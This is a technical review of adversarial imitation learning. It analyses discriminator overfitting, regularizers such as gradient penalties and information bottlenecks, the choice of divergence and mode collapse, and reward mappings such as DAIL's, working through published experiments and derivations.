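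## Controlled experiments on discriminator overfitting

A discriminator overfits when it separates expert from learner by features peculiar to the sampled demonstrations. The problem has a statistical part, caused by too few demonstrations, and an optimization part, which arises when the discriminator improves much faster than the policy and the policy receives an almost constant reward. More data reduces the statistical part but may have no effect on the optimization part. Most experiments add a regularizer to the discriminator and measure what changes, which makes the two parts hard to tell apart.

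### Two routes to a perfect discriminator

Suppose a state is a single number, and the expert and learner both visit the range from 0 to 1 uniformly. The ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, which gives a GAIL reward of 0.69. But a flexible network trained on 20 demonstrations can output nearly 1 in a narrow band around each demonstration and nearly 0 elsewhere. If each band is 0.001 wide, at least 98% of the learner's new states receive almost no reward, even though its policy is already perfect. Several thousand demonstrations would fill most of the gaps. These calculations, and those for ideal discriminators below, are original to this report.

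If the learner's states instead lie between 2 and 3, a discriminator of the form D(x) = σ(k(1.5 − x)) classifies every state correctly for any positive k, however many demonstrations there are. With k = 1, the reward is 0.47 at state 2 and 0.20 at state 3, so the learner gains by moving towards the expert. With k = 20, both rewards are below 0.0001. Further training raises k because a sharper boundary lowers the classification loss. Joint training then fails because the policy gets almost no reward signal, even though the discriminator's optimizer is working correctly.

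Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, trained a discriminator without a policy training against it. It had to distinguish expert demonstrations from a fixed set of one million supplementary ones of unknown quality. They compared a standard discriminator with one that had an added penalty, the average of (D − p_E/(p_E + p_S))², where p_E and p_S are separate estimates of how likely each data set is to contain a given pair. The penalized discriminator converged faster and more stably, most clearly with few expert demonstrations. Two-player dynamics can't explain the standard discriminator's slower, less stable convergence, because no policy was changing in response. However, a small expert set also makes the two classes very unequal in size, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that imbalance from the effect of having little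 expert data.

### Why a flat reward differs from a vanishing gradient

The worry about overly accurate discriminators comes from image GANs, where the generator receives the discriminator's gradient directly and uses it to determine how to change each pixel. As Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) recount in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, Arjovsky and Bottou showed in 2017 that if real and generated images don't overlap, the optimal discriminator classifies them perfectly and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the generator stops learning.

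A GAIL policy normally receives only a scalar reward at each time step and learns by comparing the rewards of different actions. It can therefore still learn from a discriminator whose output is piecewise constant, with zero gradient almost everywhere, if some of its actions earn a higher reward than others, but it stops learning when they all earn the same reward.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested whether it helps to pass the discriminator's gradient directly to the policy, as a GAN does with its generator. Their policy normally learns from a critic, a network that predicts long-term reward using the value of the discriminator's reward but not its gradient. They added the reward's gradient to the policy update whenever it pointed in a similar direction to the critic's. The two almost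 never aligned, and the results didn't improve. The reward's gradient covers only one step and ignores later rewards, a problem that image generators don't have.

A policy also has less control over the discriminator's input than an image generator does. The generator produces every pixel, but a robot can't change the lighting or the initial positions of objects. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) suggests that irrelevant features may therefore cause more trouble in motor control than in image generation.

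Changing the reward mapping replaces one problem with another. In the example with k = 20, AIRL's mapping, log D − log(1 − D), gives rewards of −10 at state 2 and −30 at state 3. That reward still favours moving towards the expert, but its size grows without limit as the discriminator sharpens. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, point out the same difficulty with log D, which goes to minus infinity on pairs that the discriminator is sure are not the expert's. They train D to maximize

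E_expert[D] + E_π[H(D)]

where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. The best D is then σ(ρ_E/ρ_π), which never falls below 1/2, so the reward log D stays between −0.69 and 0. But every pair that the expert never visits gets exactly −0.69. This objective cures the numerical explosion and leaves the saturation in place.

Rescaling a small reward did not help either in tests by Blondé and colleagues. Neither of the two methods they used to normalize returns improved the results, and both made them significantly worse on the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d. The reward changes throughout training, so the researchers think the normalization relied on outdated statistics.

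### Gradient penalties in off-policy GAIL

Blondé and colleagues mainly tested off-policy GAIL, which needs less interaction with the environment because it trains on a buffer of old experience. They used six simulated robots and ten demonstrations per task, keeping one step in 20, which left about 500 state-action pairs. On Humanoid, each pair has 393 dimensions, so a network can easily isolate all 500.

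Write ℓ(D) = E_expert[−log D] + E_π[−log(1 − D)] for the ordinary discriminator loss. (Blondé and colleagues print it with the labels reversed, but their reward requires this version.) The gradient penalty changes it to

ℓ(D) + λ · E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²]

where the second average usually runs over points on straight lines between demonstrations and learner data. With k = 1, the penalty pulls the slope of D towards 1. If the slope never exceeds 1, D needs a distance of at least 0.98 to climb from 0.01 to 0.99, which rules out the 0.001-wide bands in the example. A version that penalizes only slopes above k worked about as well, which suggests that the upper limit is what matters.

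Without the gradient penalty, the agents collected almost no reward. Spectral normalization, which limits the size of the discriminator's weights, helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more but still left the agents far below the expert. With the gradient penalty, they came close to expert scores. The difference was large on every robot except the easiest, a double pendulum. All runs used the same demonstrations and five base seeds.

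With on-policy GAIL, by contrast, agents reached peak performance without the penalty, and they reached it sooner than with the penalty on Ant and HalfCheetah. The penalty sped up learning on Hopper and Walker2d and gave the best results on Humanoid. Since ten demonstrations were enough for the unpenalized on-policy agents to learn a good policy, a shortage of data can't by itself explain why the unpenalized off-policy runs collapsed.

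Blondé and colleagues attribute the problem to the off-policy critic. An overfitted discriminator produces narrow reward peaks at the demonstrations. On-policy GAIL averages rewards over long episodes, which dilutes a single peak. The off-policy critic trains on its own prediction for the next few steps, so a peak in the reward can become a peak in the predicted value, which a deterministic policy will then climb. This explanation fits the results, but the on-policy and off-policy algorithms also differ in other ways, including how they explore and which learner data the discriminator is trained on.

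They support it with a theorem about smoothness. If the reward changes by at most δ per unit of distance, the theorem limits the slope of the value function to

δ / √(1 − γ²C), with C = A² · max(1, B²)

where A and B are the largest slopes of the dynamics and of the policy. The formula is wrong. Suppose that the state never changes, the policy is constant, and the reward has slope δ. Then A = 1 and B = 0, and with γ = 0.99 the theorem gives a limit of 7.1δ. The true value is the same reward collected forever, which has slope δ/(1 − γ) = 100δ. The proof squares a sum and drops the cross terms. Keeping them gives δ/(1 − γ√C'), with C' = A²(1 + B²), provided that γ√C' is below 1.

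The qualitative conclusion that a smooth reward gives a smooth value function still holds when the dynamics don't amplify small differences. But the dynamics of legged robots often do, because a slight push can decide whether the robot falls. The theorem also requires a smooth reward, while the penalty acts on D. The slope of the reward −log(1 − D) is the slope of D divided by 1 − D, so at D = 0.99 the reward is 100 times as steep as D.

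The paper's title suggests that gradient penalties are indispensable, but the experiments don't show this, though they are stronger evidence than the theorem. Blondé and colleagues limit the claim to their own computational setting, and a later large-scale sweep found that ordinary regularizers such as dropout often work as well as gradient penalties.

### Treating the learner's data as unlabelled

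Smoothing does not change the classification task. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) argue that this task is wrong because GAIL labels everything the learner does as a negative example, including its successes. As the policy improves, the discriminator can distinguish expert data from learner data only by using features unrelated to the behaviour.

They treat the learner's data as an unlabelled mixture in which a share η are successes that resemble the demonstrations. The loss on the failures alone is then the loss on all the learner's data minus η times the corresponding loss on the demonstrations. The discriminator minimizes

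η · E_expert[−log D] + max(−β, E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)])

where β ≥ 0 is a small tolerance. The maximum is there because a flexible network could otherwise push the estimated loss on failures far below zero, which is impossible for a real loss.

That maximum also limits the collapse in the learner's average reward. GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D), so the second term compares the learner's average reward with η times the demonstrations' average reward. If η = 0.5, β = 0 and D = 0.9 on the demonstrations, the demonstrations' reward is 2.30, and lowering the learner's average reward below 1.15 doesn't reduce the loss further. However, the maximum doesn't ensure that better behaviour earns more than worse behaviour.

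Xu and Denil report a large improvement over a strong GAIL baseline in experiments that included two robot-manipulation tasks with camera images. Blondé and colleagues tried the same loss on their simulated robots, and it did not produce an expert-like policy on any of them. On Hopper the return levelled off at about 1,000, compared with 4,112 for the expert, because the agent repeated the same poor actions until the time limit. The inputs for those robots are joint positions and velocities instead of images, so the discriminator may have fewer irrelevant features to exploit. The true share of successes also rises during training, so a fixed η will be too high at the start or too low at the end.

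### Features that the learner cannot change

Any general-purpose regularizer struggles most when the expert and learner data differ visibly in a way that no behaviour can remove. Suppose the expert's robot has a light gripper and the learner's has a dark one. The ideal discriminator gives D = 0 on every image of the learner, whatever the learner does. GAIL's objective then has the same value for every policy, so every policy is an exact solution, and neither more demonstrations nor a better optimizer would help. Of the four errors, this is closest to misspecification, because the method wrongly assumes that the learner could produce the expert's observations.

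*SeMAIL* (2023) tested an extreme version of this with a simulated cheetah, placing different videos behind the expert and the learner. In the baseline, whose representation kept the background, the discriminator's output was close to zero on the learner's behaviour, so the agent got almost no positive signal. With the background removed from the representation, the output was close to 0.5 and the agent could learn.

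Żołna and colleagues studied subtler differences, using simulated robot arms, camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. They gave the discriminator two extra sets of images, one from the expert and one from the learner, which should differ only in irrelevant ways. The opening frames of each episode work well, because neither side has done much by then. If ℓ' is the ordinary loss on these extra images, the discriminator minimizes

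ℓ(D) − 1[accuracy on the extra images ≥ 1/2] · ℓ'(D)

When the discriminator can distinguish the opening frames, the second term trains it to misclassify them until its accuracy falls below one half.

The method also restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten consecutive steps. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator continues to associate it with the expert. The reward stays informative because the learner's data never match the expert's. The final discriminator therefore depends partly on where the episodes stopped.

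The full method reached expert level on all four tasks in the main comparison, which involved lifting, stacking and inserting objects. GAIL with the early restarts but without the extra images did worse on every task and failed completely at insertion. No irrelevant features had been added deliberately to these tasks, but Żołna and colleagues suspect that the discriminator used irrelevant details that were already there, such as the positions of other objects. When they added an irrelevant feature by changing the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations, GAIL with restarts became worse at lifting, while the full method still solved the task.

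All these agents, including the GAIL baselines, already used data augmentation against ordinary overfitting, so augmentation alone was evidently not enough. Żołna and colleagues argue that strong regularization can even make the problem worse, because a discriminator with limited capacity will use colour and ignore the quality of the grasp if colour is easier to detect. Unlike a gradient penalty, their remedy requires a person to know which images contain no information about the task.

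### Limiting the discriminator's information

Peng and colleagues limit how much the discriminator can learn about each input. An encoder first turns the input x into a random code z, and the classifier sees only the code. The loss becomes

ℓ(D) + β · (E[KL(E(z|x) ‖ r(z))] − I_c)

Here E(z|x) is the distribution of codes for the input x, r(z) is a fixed normal distribution, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The average divergence is an upper bound on how much information the code carries about the input. The multiplier β rises when this average is above the limit I_c and falls when it is below. A limit of 0.5, the value used in most of the imitation experiments, keeps the accuracy of telling expert codes from learner codes to at most about 95% when there are equal numbers of each.

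A simulated humanoid was trained to copy each motion from a single recorded clip of roughly 100 samples. The table gives the average joint-angle error, in radians, over three seeds.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| GAIL with bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
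| GAIL with both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

On the dance clip, GAIL's discriminator quickly became almost perfectly accurate. Adding plain noise to its input didn't prevent this, and the random encoder without an information budget only delayed it. With the budget, accuracy settled at about 80%. Accuracy at the saddle point would be 50%, so the discriminator could still distinguish the clip from the learner's motion.

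These runs show that imitation is poor when the discriminator is too accurate, and that limiting its accuracy helps. With one clip per motion, though, the discriminator can become perfect by either route, and the bottleneck makes both harder. In some cases, the choice of network mattered about as much as the bottleneck. Replacing an older discriminator design with the new one reduced the backflip error from 1.33 to 0.74, even without a bottleneck.

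A limit that is too tight also does harm. When Peng and colleagues fixed β at a large value, the policy learned faster at first but ended up worse than with the adaptive β. The strong penalty made early optimization easier but hid differences that the policy needed later.

### The maze experiments

Imitation scores don't show whether a regularizer improves the recovered reward. Peng and colleagues tested this separately by adding the bottleneck to AIRL's reward and shaping functions. They recovered a reward in one maze, then used it to train a new policy from scratch in the maze's mirror image. They did this with the C-maze from Fu and colleagues and a larger S-maze that has a second internal wall. The table gives true returns in the mirrored mazes, with standard deviations over five runs.

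| Method | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| AIRL with encoder, no information limit | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL with encoder and limit | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| AIRL with encoder, limit and gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the S-maze experiment, the reward recovered from the same demonstrations went from useless to good enough for expert performance in a new maze. The demonstrations must therefore have contained enough information, which plain AIRL failed to extract. Data were plentiful, with 535 trajectories for a task in which the agent observes only two coordinates. The discriminator also took 100 gradient steps between policy updates, so it could easily have improved faster than the policy. Both facts suggest that the failure came from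 optimization.

The table is less clear about which component caused the improvement. In the C-maze, the gradient penalty alone did as well as the full combination. In the S-maze, the encoder without any limit on information produced most of the bottleneck's improvement over plain AIRL. Adding the limit contributed another 11.7 points, about half the standard error of that difference. Peng and colleagues cite the drop without the limit in both mazes as evidence that the limit matters, but the drop is large compared with the noise only in the C-maze. They also didn't report a run with the encoder and the gradient penalty but no limit, so the limit may not be necessary for the S-maze success.

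Every experiment of this kind leaves it unclear why the regularizer helped. If a regularizer improves the result on the same data, the unregularized run did not return the best reward available. But the regularizer also changes which rewards training can return, or at least which it favours. It can make optimization easier, reduce the influence of chance features of the sample, and exclude some rewards, so the gain combines changes in optimization, statistical and approximation error.

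In the one-state example, the true reward is 0.847. Suppose the expert happens to take action 1 in 16 of 20 demonstrations. The exact solution is then ln(16/4) = 1.386, an error of 0.539. Capping the reward at 0.9 cuts the error to 0.053. Someone who saw only these two results might conclude that the cap had stabilized training, but both solutions are exact and the whole gain is statistical.

A similar doubt applies to the maze experiments. Their reward is based on distance to the goal, so it is smooth, and both the bottleneck and the gradient penalty favour smooth rewards. These methods might help less if the true reward changed abruptly.

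Repeating the comparison with many more demonstrations would show how much of the gain is statistical, since the statistical part should shrink with more data. Starting unregularized AIRL from the regularized solution would test whether the original failure was an optimization problem. If training stayed near the good reward, the original run had probably failed to find a solution that its own objective allowed. If it drifted back to a useless reward, the regularizer had probably changed the solution rather than only helping the optimizer reach it.

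In the C-maze, some error also remains after regularization. With the gradient penalty, all five runs reach similar returns, but their average is 4 points below the expert's. One possible cause is that the agent controls its acceleration but cannot observe its velocity. AIRL's theorem requires the shaping function to equal the expert's soft value function, which it can't do if a state's value depends on velocity and velocity isn't in its input.

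## Experiments on mode collapse and the choice of divergence

Besides regularizing the discriminator, one can change the divergence, the measure of difference between expert and learner that training minimizes. This choice matters most when the demonstrations contain several distinct behaviours, or modes, because the learner may drop some of them (mode collapse).

The policy class may be too simple to represent several modes. A Gaussian policy, a common choice for simulated robots, has a single peak in each state, so the divergence determines whether the learner drops a mode or spreads its actions across the gap between modes. Even a flexible policy can collapse if it never samples the missing behaviour, or if training cycles between modes, with the policy leaving each one when the discriminator starts to penalize it. In that case, a single checkpoint looks collapsed, but the checkpoints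 together cover every mode.

Detecting mode collapse requires counting how often each behaviour occurs, because the true return doesn't show it. If passing an obstacle on the left scores as well as passing it on the right, a learner that does both gets the same return as a learner that does only one.

### A two-peaked expert and a one-peaked policy

Suppose a driver avoids an obstacle by steering left half the time and right half the time. The steering angles are normally distributed around −1 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and angles between −0.5 and 0.5 hit the obstacle. The learner's policy is a single normal distribution with any mean and standard deviation. (The calculations in this example, and the later ones that build on it, are the author's own.)

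The forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π), averages log(ρ_E/ρ_π) over the expert's actions, so it is large if the learner almost never does something that the expert does. The reverse KL divergence, KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E), averages log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the learner's actions, so it is large if the learner does things that the expert almost never does.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Hits the obstacle |
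|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, deviation 0.2 | 24.3 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.6% |
| Mean 0, deviation 1.02 | 0.94 | 3.71 | 0.26 | 38% |

Minimizing the reverse KL exactly gives the first policy or its mirror image, either of which drops a mode. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also lower for the first policy than for the second. Minimizing the forward KL exactly gives the second policy, which covers both modes but crashes more than a third of the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes the same contrast between concentrating on one mode and averaging over several. A policy with two peaks could copy the expert and bring all three divergences to zero, so with unlimited data the choice of divergence affects the best policy only if the policy class is too simple to represent the expert.

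A flexible policy can still get stuck at the first solution. That learner steers to one side twice as often as the expert and never to the other, so the ideal D is 1/3 wherever it goes and its reward is constant. But if it steers left even 1% of the time, AIRL's reward is 3.9 on the left and −0.7 on the right, which quickly restores the missing mode. With a flexible policy and a good discriminator, collapse therefore lasts only if the learner almost completely stops exploring the other side.

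### What each reward mapping minimizes

Let ℓ = log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which equals log D − log(1 − D) for an ideal discriminator. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) used ℓ to compare existing methods and to design FAIRL, a variant of AIRL intended to minimize the forward KL. The last three columns give the reward where the expert goes a third as often as the learner, equally often, and three times as often.

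| Method | Reward | Stated divergence | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + e^ℓ) | Jensen-Shannon | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| AIRL | ℓ | Reverse KL | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ e^ℓ | Forward KL | 0.37 | 0 | −3.30 |
| log D | −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | Unnamed | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.29 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues use the name GAIL for the log D mapping, while *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists the mapping separately from GAIL. The mapping minimizes KL(m ‖ ρ_E), where m is the average of the expert and policy occupancy measures.

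Reinforcement learning treats the reward as fixed during each policy update. With an ideal discriminator and small updates, any mapping that increases with ℓ lowers the divergence

Σ ρ_E · f(ρ_π / ρ_E), where −f′(x) is the reward at ρ_E/ρ_π = 1/x

The function f is convex because the reward increases with ℓ. So if the policy is unrestricted and all episodes have the same length, the expert's policy is the exact solution for every strictly increasing mapping.

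FAIRL's mapping increases up to ℓ = −1 and then falls. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that the learner's average FAIRL reward is proportional to minus the forward KL. However, changing the policy affects that average through both the learner's actions and the ideal discriminator, and a policy update accounts only for the actions. In the one-state example, if the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.7 and the learner with probability 0.6, FAIRL's rewards are −0.18 for action 1 and 0.22 for action 2, so the update moves the learner away from the expert.

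The same distinction shows that f-MAX does provide a training signal for the forward KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues, who also propose f-MAX as a general method for minimizing divergences, argue that it fails in this case because the reward would be ρ_E/ρ_π, whose average is 1 for every policy, leaving "no signal to train the policy". But a policy learns from differences between rewards. In the one-state example, the rewards are 1.17 for action 1 and 0.75 for action 2. They average 1 under the learner's policy, but they still push it towards the expert and give exactly the gradient of the forward KL.

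FAIRL nevertheless did well in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments on four simulated robots. With four demonstrations and three seeds, FAIRL scored 6,607 on Ant and 7,924 on HalfCheetah, while AIRL scored 6,024 and 8,043. The discriminator may have recognized the learner easily, which would have kept ℓ below −1, where FAIRL's reward still increases with ℓ. The settings they searched are consistent with this, since the gradient penalty weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 for FAIRL and from 2 to 16 for AIRL, and a weaker penalty allows a sharper discriminator.

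These scores show what the methods can achieve with careful tuning, but not how reliably they achieve it. For each method, robot and number of demonstrations, the researchers tried 16 settings, and within each run they kept the checkpoint with the best true return, which hides any later collapse. On Ant, AIRL worked over a wider range of settings, although each setting had only one seed. The researchers also clipped ℓ to between −10 and 10, which keeps AIRL's reward in that range but still lets FAIRL's reach about −220,000. As Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments couldn't test whether FAIRL covers more modes, because the experts had no distinct modes.

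### Experiments with several modes

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, 2019) separated the effect of the objective from that of training by calculating each policy's exact divergence from the expert, without an optimizer. In one task, the expert chooses actions a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner can always choose a, always choose b, or follow a mixed policy that takes a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. A single-mode policy, which always chooses a or always chooses b, had the lowest reverse KL, while the mixed policy had the lowest forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence.

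They conclude that GAIL often interpolates unsafely between modes. By direct calculation, however, its Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower for the mixed policy only if ε is above 0.25, which means that the learner takes the bad action less than half the time. In the steering example, the same divergence is lower for a single mode. Whether GAIL drops modes or interpolates between them therefore depends on which policies are available.

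Ke and colleagues found the same pattern in a 3 × 3 grid with an undesirable centre, where the demonstrations took more than one route. Training with policy gradients gave similar results in both tasks, so the objective and the limited policy class are enough to explain these failures, without any problem in optimization.

Their robot experiments are less informative about modes because the experts had only one. Training was slow and got stuck at several saddle points until the researchers mixed in the true reward with a weight of 0.2, which meant the learner was no longer doing pure imitation. After that change, the reverse KL scored higher than GAIL on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah and similarly on the three other robots.

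Ke and colleagues also prove that the divergence between state-action frequencies is never larger than the divergence between whole trajectories, so the former can miss a loss of modes. Suppose half of the experts take action a twice and the other half take b twice, and the state does not record the first action. A learner that picks a or b with equal probability each time matches the state-action frequencies exactly, but half of its trajectories mix the two actions, which no expert does.

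In 2017, Li, Song and Ermon proposed InfoGAIL, which is instead designed to identify the hidden modes and learn a policy for each. Ke and colleagues report that Li, Song and Ermon had also seen ordinary GAIL interpolate between modes. Ke and colleagues object that recovering every mode would be too slow when there are many, and that imitating one is often enough. One mode may be enough for driving around an obstacle, but not for recovering a reward, because the expert's equal use of both sides is evidence that both are equally good.

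### Bounded rewards in f-VIM

Ke and colleagues' training method, f-VIM, has a version for each divergence. For the forward KL, the discriminator's raw output v maximizes

E_expert[v] − E_π[exp(v − 1)]

and the policy's reward is exp(v − 1). Raising v by 10 multiplies the reward by about 22,000. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, found that neither the forward nor the reverse KL version completed a run on any of their four robots, because the policy's gradients exploded. Clipping the gradients allowed the forward KL version to train, but its policies were still weaker than those from their own method. The reverse KL version still failed to learn a useful policy.

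Their remedy is to choose the reward first and then derive the discriminator's objective from it. They use the sigmoid σ(v), which stays between 0 and 1. For the forward KL, the discriminator then maximizes

E_expert[1 + log σ(v)] − E_π[σ(v)]

This also changes what training minimizes. The ideal reward, previously ρ_E/ρ_π, is now capped at 1, so the learner gains nothing extra from visiting places it has badly neglected. In the steering example, the new objective is 0.15 for the one-sided policy and 0.51 for the wide one, so minimizing it favors dropping a mode, whereas minimizing the original forward KL strongly favors covering both.

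The change to the reverse KL is even larger. An ideal discriminator would give no reward unless the expert visited a place more than e ≈ 2.7 times as often as the learner, so a learner already close to the expert would get no signal. In practice this version still trained well, perhaps because real discriminators don't reach the ideal and the policy optimizer magnifies small differences by normalizing its estimates of how good each action is.

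Arumugam and colleagues compared four divergences using 20 demonstrations and ten seeds. When the demonstrations included actions, every divergence led to near-optimal policies on all four robots. The results differed more when the learner had only the expert's states. The forward KL and total variation (half the sum of absolute differences) did best on Hopper, the reverse KL on HalfCheetah, and total variation and the standard GAN objective on Walker.

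They also tested a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at the expert's data, the type Mescheder and colleagues used to stabilize the Dirac-GAN. The penalty was crucial to the gains in the state-only experiments, but it generally didn't help when the learner also had access to the actions. It hurt performance on Ant in both settings. The ranking of divergences therefore depends partly on the regularizer. These results also don't show which divergence covers more modes, because all the demonstrations came from trained agents on standard robot tasks.

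### A language model's search for a better mapping

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* searched for a mapping automatically, starting from the four mappings in the table above, each represented as computer code. In each generation, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of mappings with their scores and wrote new ones that combined or modified them. The researchers trained a policy with each new mapping and kept the best mappings for the next generation. They evaluated 200 candidates in three hours on SpaceInvaders, one of the simplified Atari games in MinAtar.

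A candidate's score was its Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the learner's state-action pairs to match the expert's. The best mapping was

r(ℓ) = 0.5 · σ(ℓ) · (tanh ℓ + 1)

which equals σ(ℓ) · σ(2ℓ). The resulting method, Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL), had a 20% lower Wasserstein distance and a 12.5% higher normalized return on SpaceInvaders than GAIL, the best of the starting methods.

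The researchers write that this mapping does not correspond to a valid f-divergence, the class that includes all the divergences above, and therefore lacks theoretical guarantees. But the mapping increases with ℓ, so their own derivation gives f′(x) = −1/((1 + x)(1 + x²)), which is the derivative of a convex function. DAIL therefore does have a valid f-divergence, although probably no one would have chosen it by hand. With an unrestricted policy and fixed-length episodes, DAIL's exact solution is the expert's policy.

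They then tested DAIL on two other MinAtar games and on five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations per task and 16 seeds. It clearly beat all the earlier mappings on the games. On the robots, its average score was significantly higher, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. It also beat GAIL on SpaceInvaders when paired with a policy optimizer that had not been used in the search.

FAIRL did poorly on both the games and the robots, as it had in an earlier large sweep. The researchers attribute this to its unbounded negative rewards. Another possible explanation is that when ℓ is between −1 and 0, FAIRL gives a lower reward for behaviour more like the expert's. Most values of ℓ in the DAIL and GAIL runs on SpaceInvaders were in that range.

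The researchers attribute DAIL's advantage to its bounded reward, which is almost zero for near-random behaviour. At ℓ = −2, DAIL's reward is 0.002, while GAIL's is 0.13. DAIL's reward is the product of σ(2ℓ) and σ(ℓ), and a quicker test of the same idea compared this product with each factor alone. The product did best, followed by σ(2ℓ) and then σ(ℓ), which gives poor behaviour the most reward of the three.

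Part of DAIL's gain on MinAtar may also come from weakening an incentive to stay alive. GAIL's reward is always positive, so where episodes vary in length, as they did in MinAtar, an agent can collect more reward by surviving longer. DAIL weakens this incentive by giving a smaller reward for near-random behaviour. On the robots, every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the incentive can't matter, and DAIL's advantage was less consistent.

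The main comparison used a gradient penalty on the discriminator. The researchers also tried other regularizers on the three games. The results below are average returns with standard errors, normalized so that the expert's return is 1.

| Discriminator regularizer | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.04 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
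| Spectral normalization | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.05 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.03 |

GAIL did better than DAIL without a regularizer and with the entropy bonus. The difference without a regularizer is only about one standard error, but the difference with the bonus is much larger than the noise and comes mainly from the game Asterix, where DAIL scored 0.12 and GAIL 0.48. These averages include SpaceInvaders, the game used for the search. Excluding it shrinks DAIL's lead under weight decay from 0.20 to about 0.06.

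GAIL without a regularizer scored as well as DAIL with the gradient penalty, so much of DAIL's advantage in the main comparison on the games could come from pairing GAIL with an unhelpful regularizer. The search also evaluated each candidate mapping under fixed training settings, which may have favoured a mapping suited to them. A fairer comparison would tune the regularizer separately for each mapping.

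A second search on SpaceInvaders produced mappings with very similar shapes, and a search on Breakout placed DAIL's mapping among its top five. So the result did not depend on a single search, although all these searches used the same kind of score. In the steering example, a search that minimized this score would choose the wide policy, which crashes 38% of the time, because its Wasserstein distance from the expert is about 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the one-sided policy.

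DAIL's policies on HalfCheetah also became less random than GAIL's, with a level of randomness close to that of an agent trained on the true reward. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a clearer reward. If the expert has several modes, lower randomness could equally mean that the learner had dropped some of them.

### What a dropped mode does to the recovered reward

Changing the mapping doesn't make an ordinary discriminator useful as a reward function. *f-IRL* (2020) notes that FAIRL and the reverse KL version of f-MAX fail to recover a reward for the same reason GAIL does.

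AIRL's discriminator can retain a reward, but not for behaviour that the learner has dropped. Suppose the learner in the steering example always steers right, so that the logarithm of its probability density at the angle −1 is −49.3. AIRL's discriminator gives D > 0.99 at that angle for any f above −44.7. The correct value of f is close to 0, so f could be more than 40 units too low, or any amount too high, with almost no effect on the classification loss. The reward for steering left would depend largely on the network's starting weights and how it generalizes from other angles. A new policy trained on that reward might avoid the left side altogether, even though the expert steered left and right equally often.

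This error counts as optimization error under the definition used here, because an exact maximum-entropy solver given the same demonstrations would recover a good reward for both sides. However, the optimizer may have found the best policy in a class that allows only one peak. In that case, more training wouldn't help, but a policy with two peaks would. Researchers who want to measure failed optimization should therefore first check that the policy class can represent the expert.

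The same check matters when comparing mappings. With a one-peaked policy, a new mapping can change which modes the learner keeps, and therefore where the reward is unconstrained. AIRL's exact solution is the same for every strictly increasing mapping if the policy is unrestricted and episodes have a fixed length. In that setting, one could train AIRL's discriminator on the same demonstrations with DAIL's mapping and with AIRL's own, then compare both recovered rewards with the exact solution. If one mapping gave a closer reward, the improvement would come from better optimization.

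## Hyperparameter sweeps and reproductions

Comparing two reward mappings fairly means tuning every other setting for each, and an adversarial method has dozens of settings. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which settings matter.

### Half a million agents

"What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?" (Orsini et al., 2021) used one program that covers almost the whole family of adversarial imitation methods, with hyperparameters drawn at random. Five of its ten tasks were walking robots, with demonstrations from a trained agent. The other five used a simulated hand that aligns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each came in two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from a person. The study used 11 demonstrations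 per task and kept only every 20th state-action pair, which leaves about 550 pairs in total for walking episodes of 1,000 steps.

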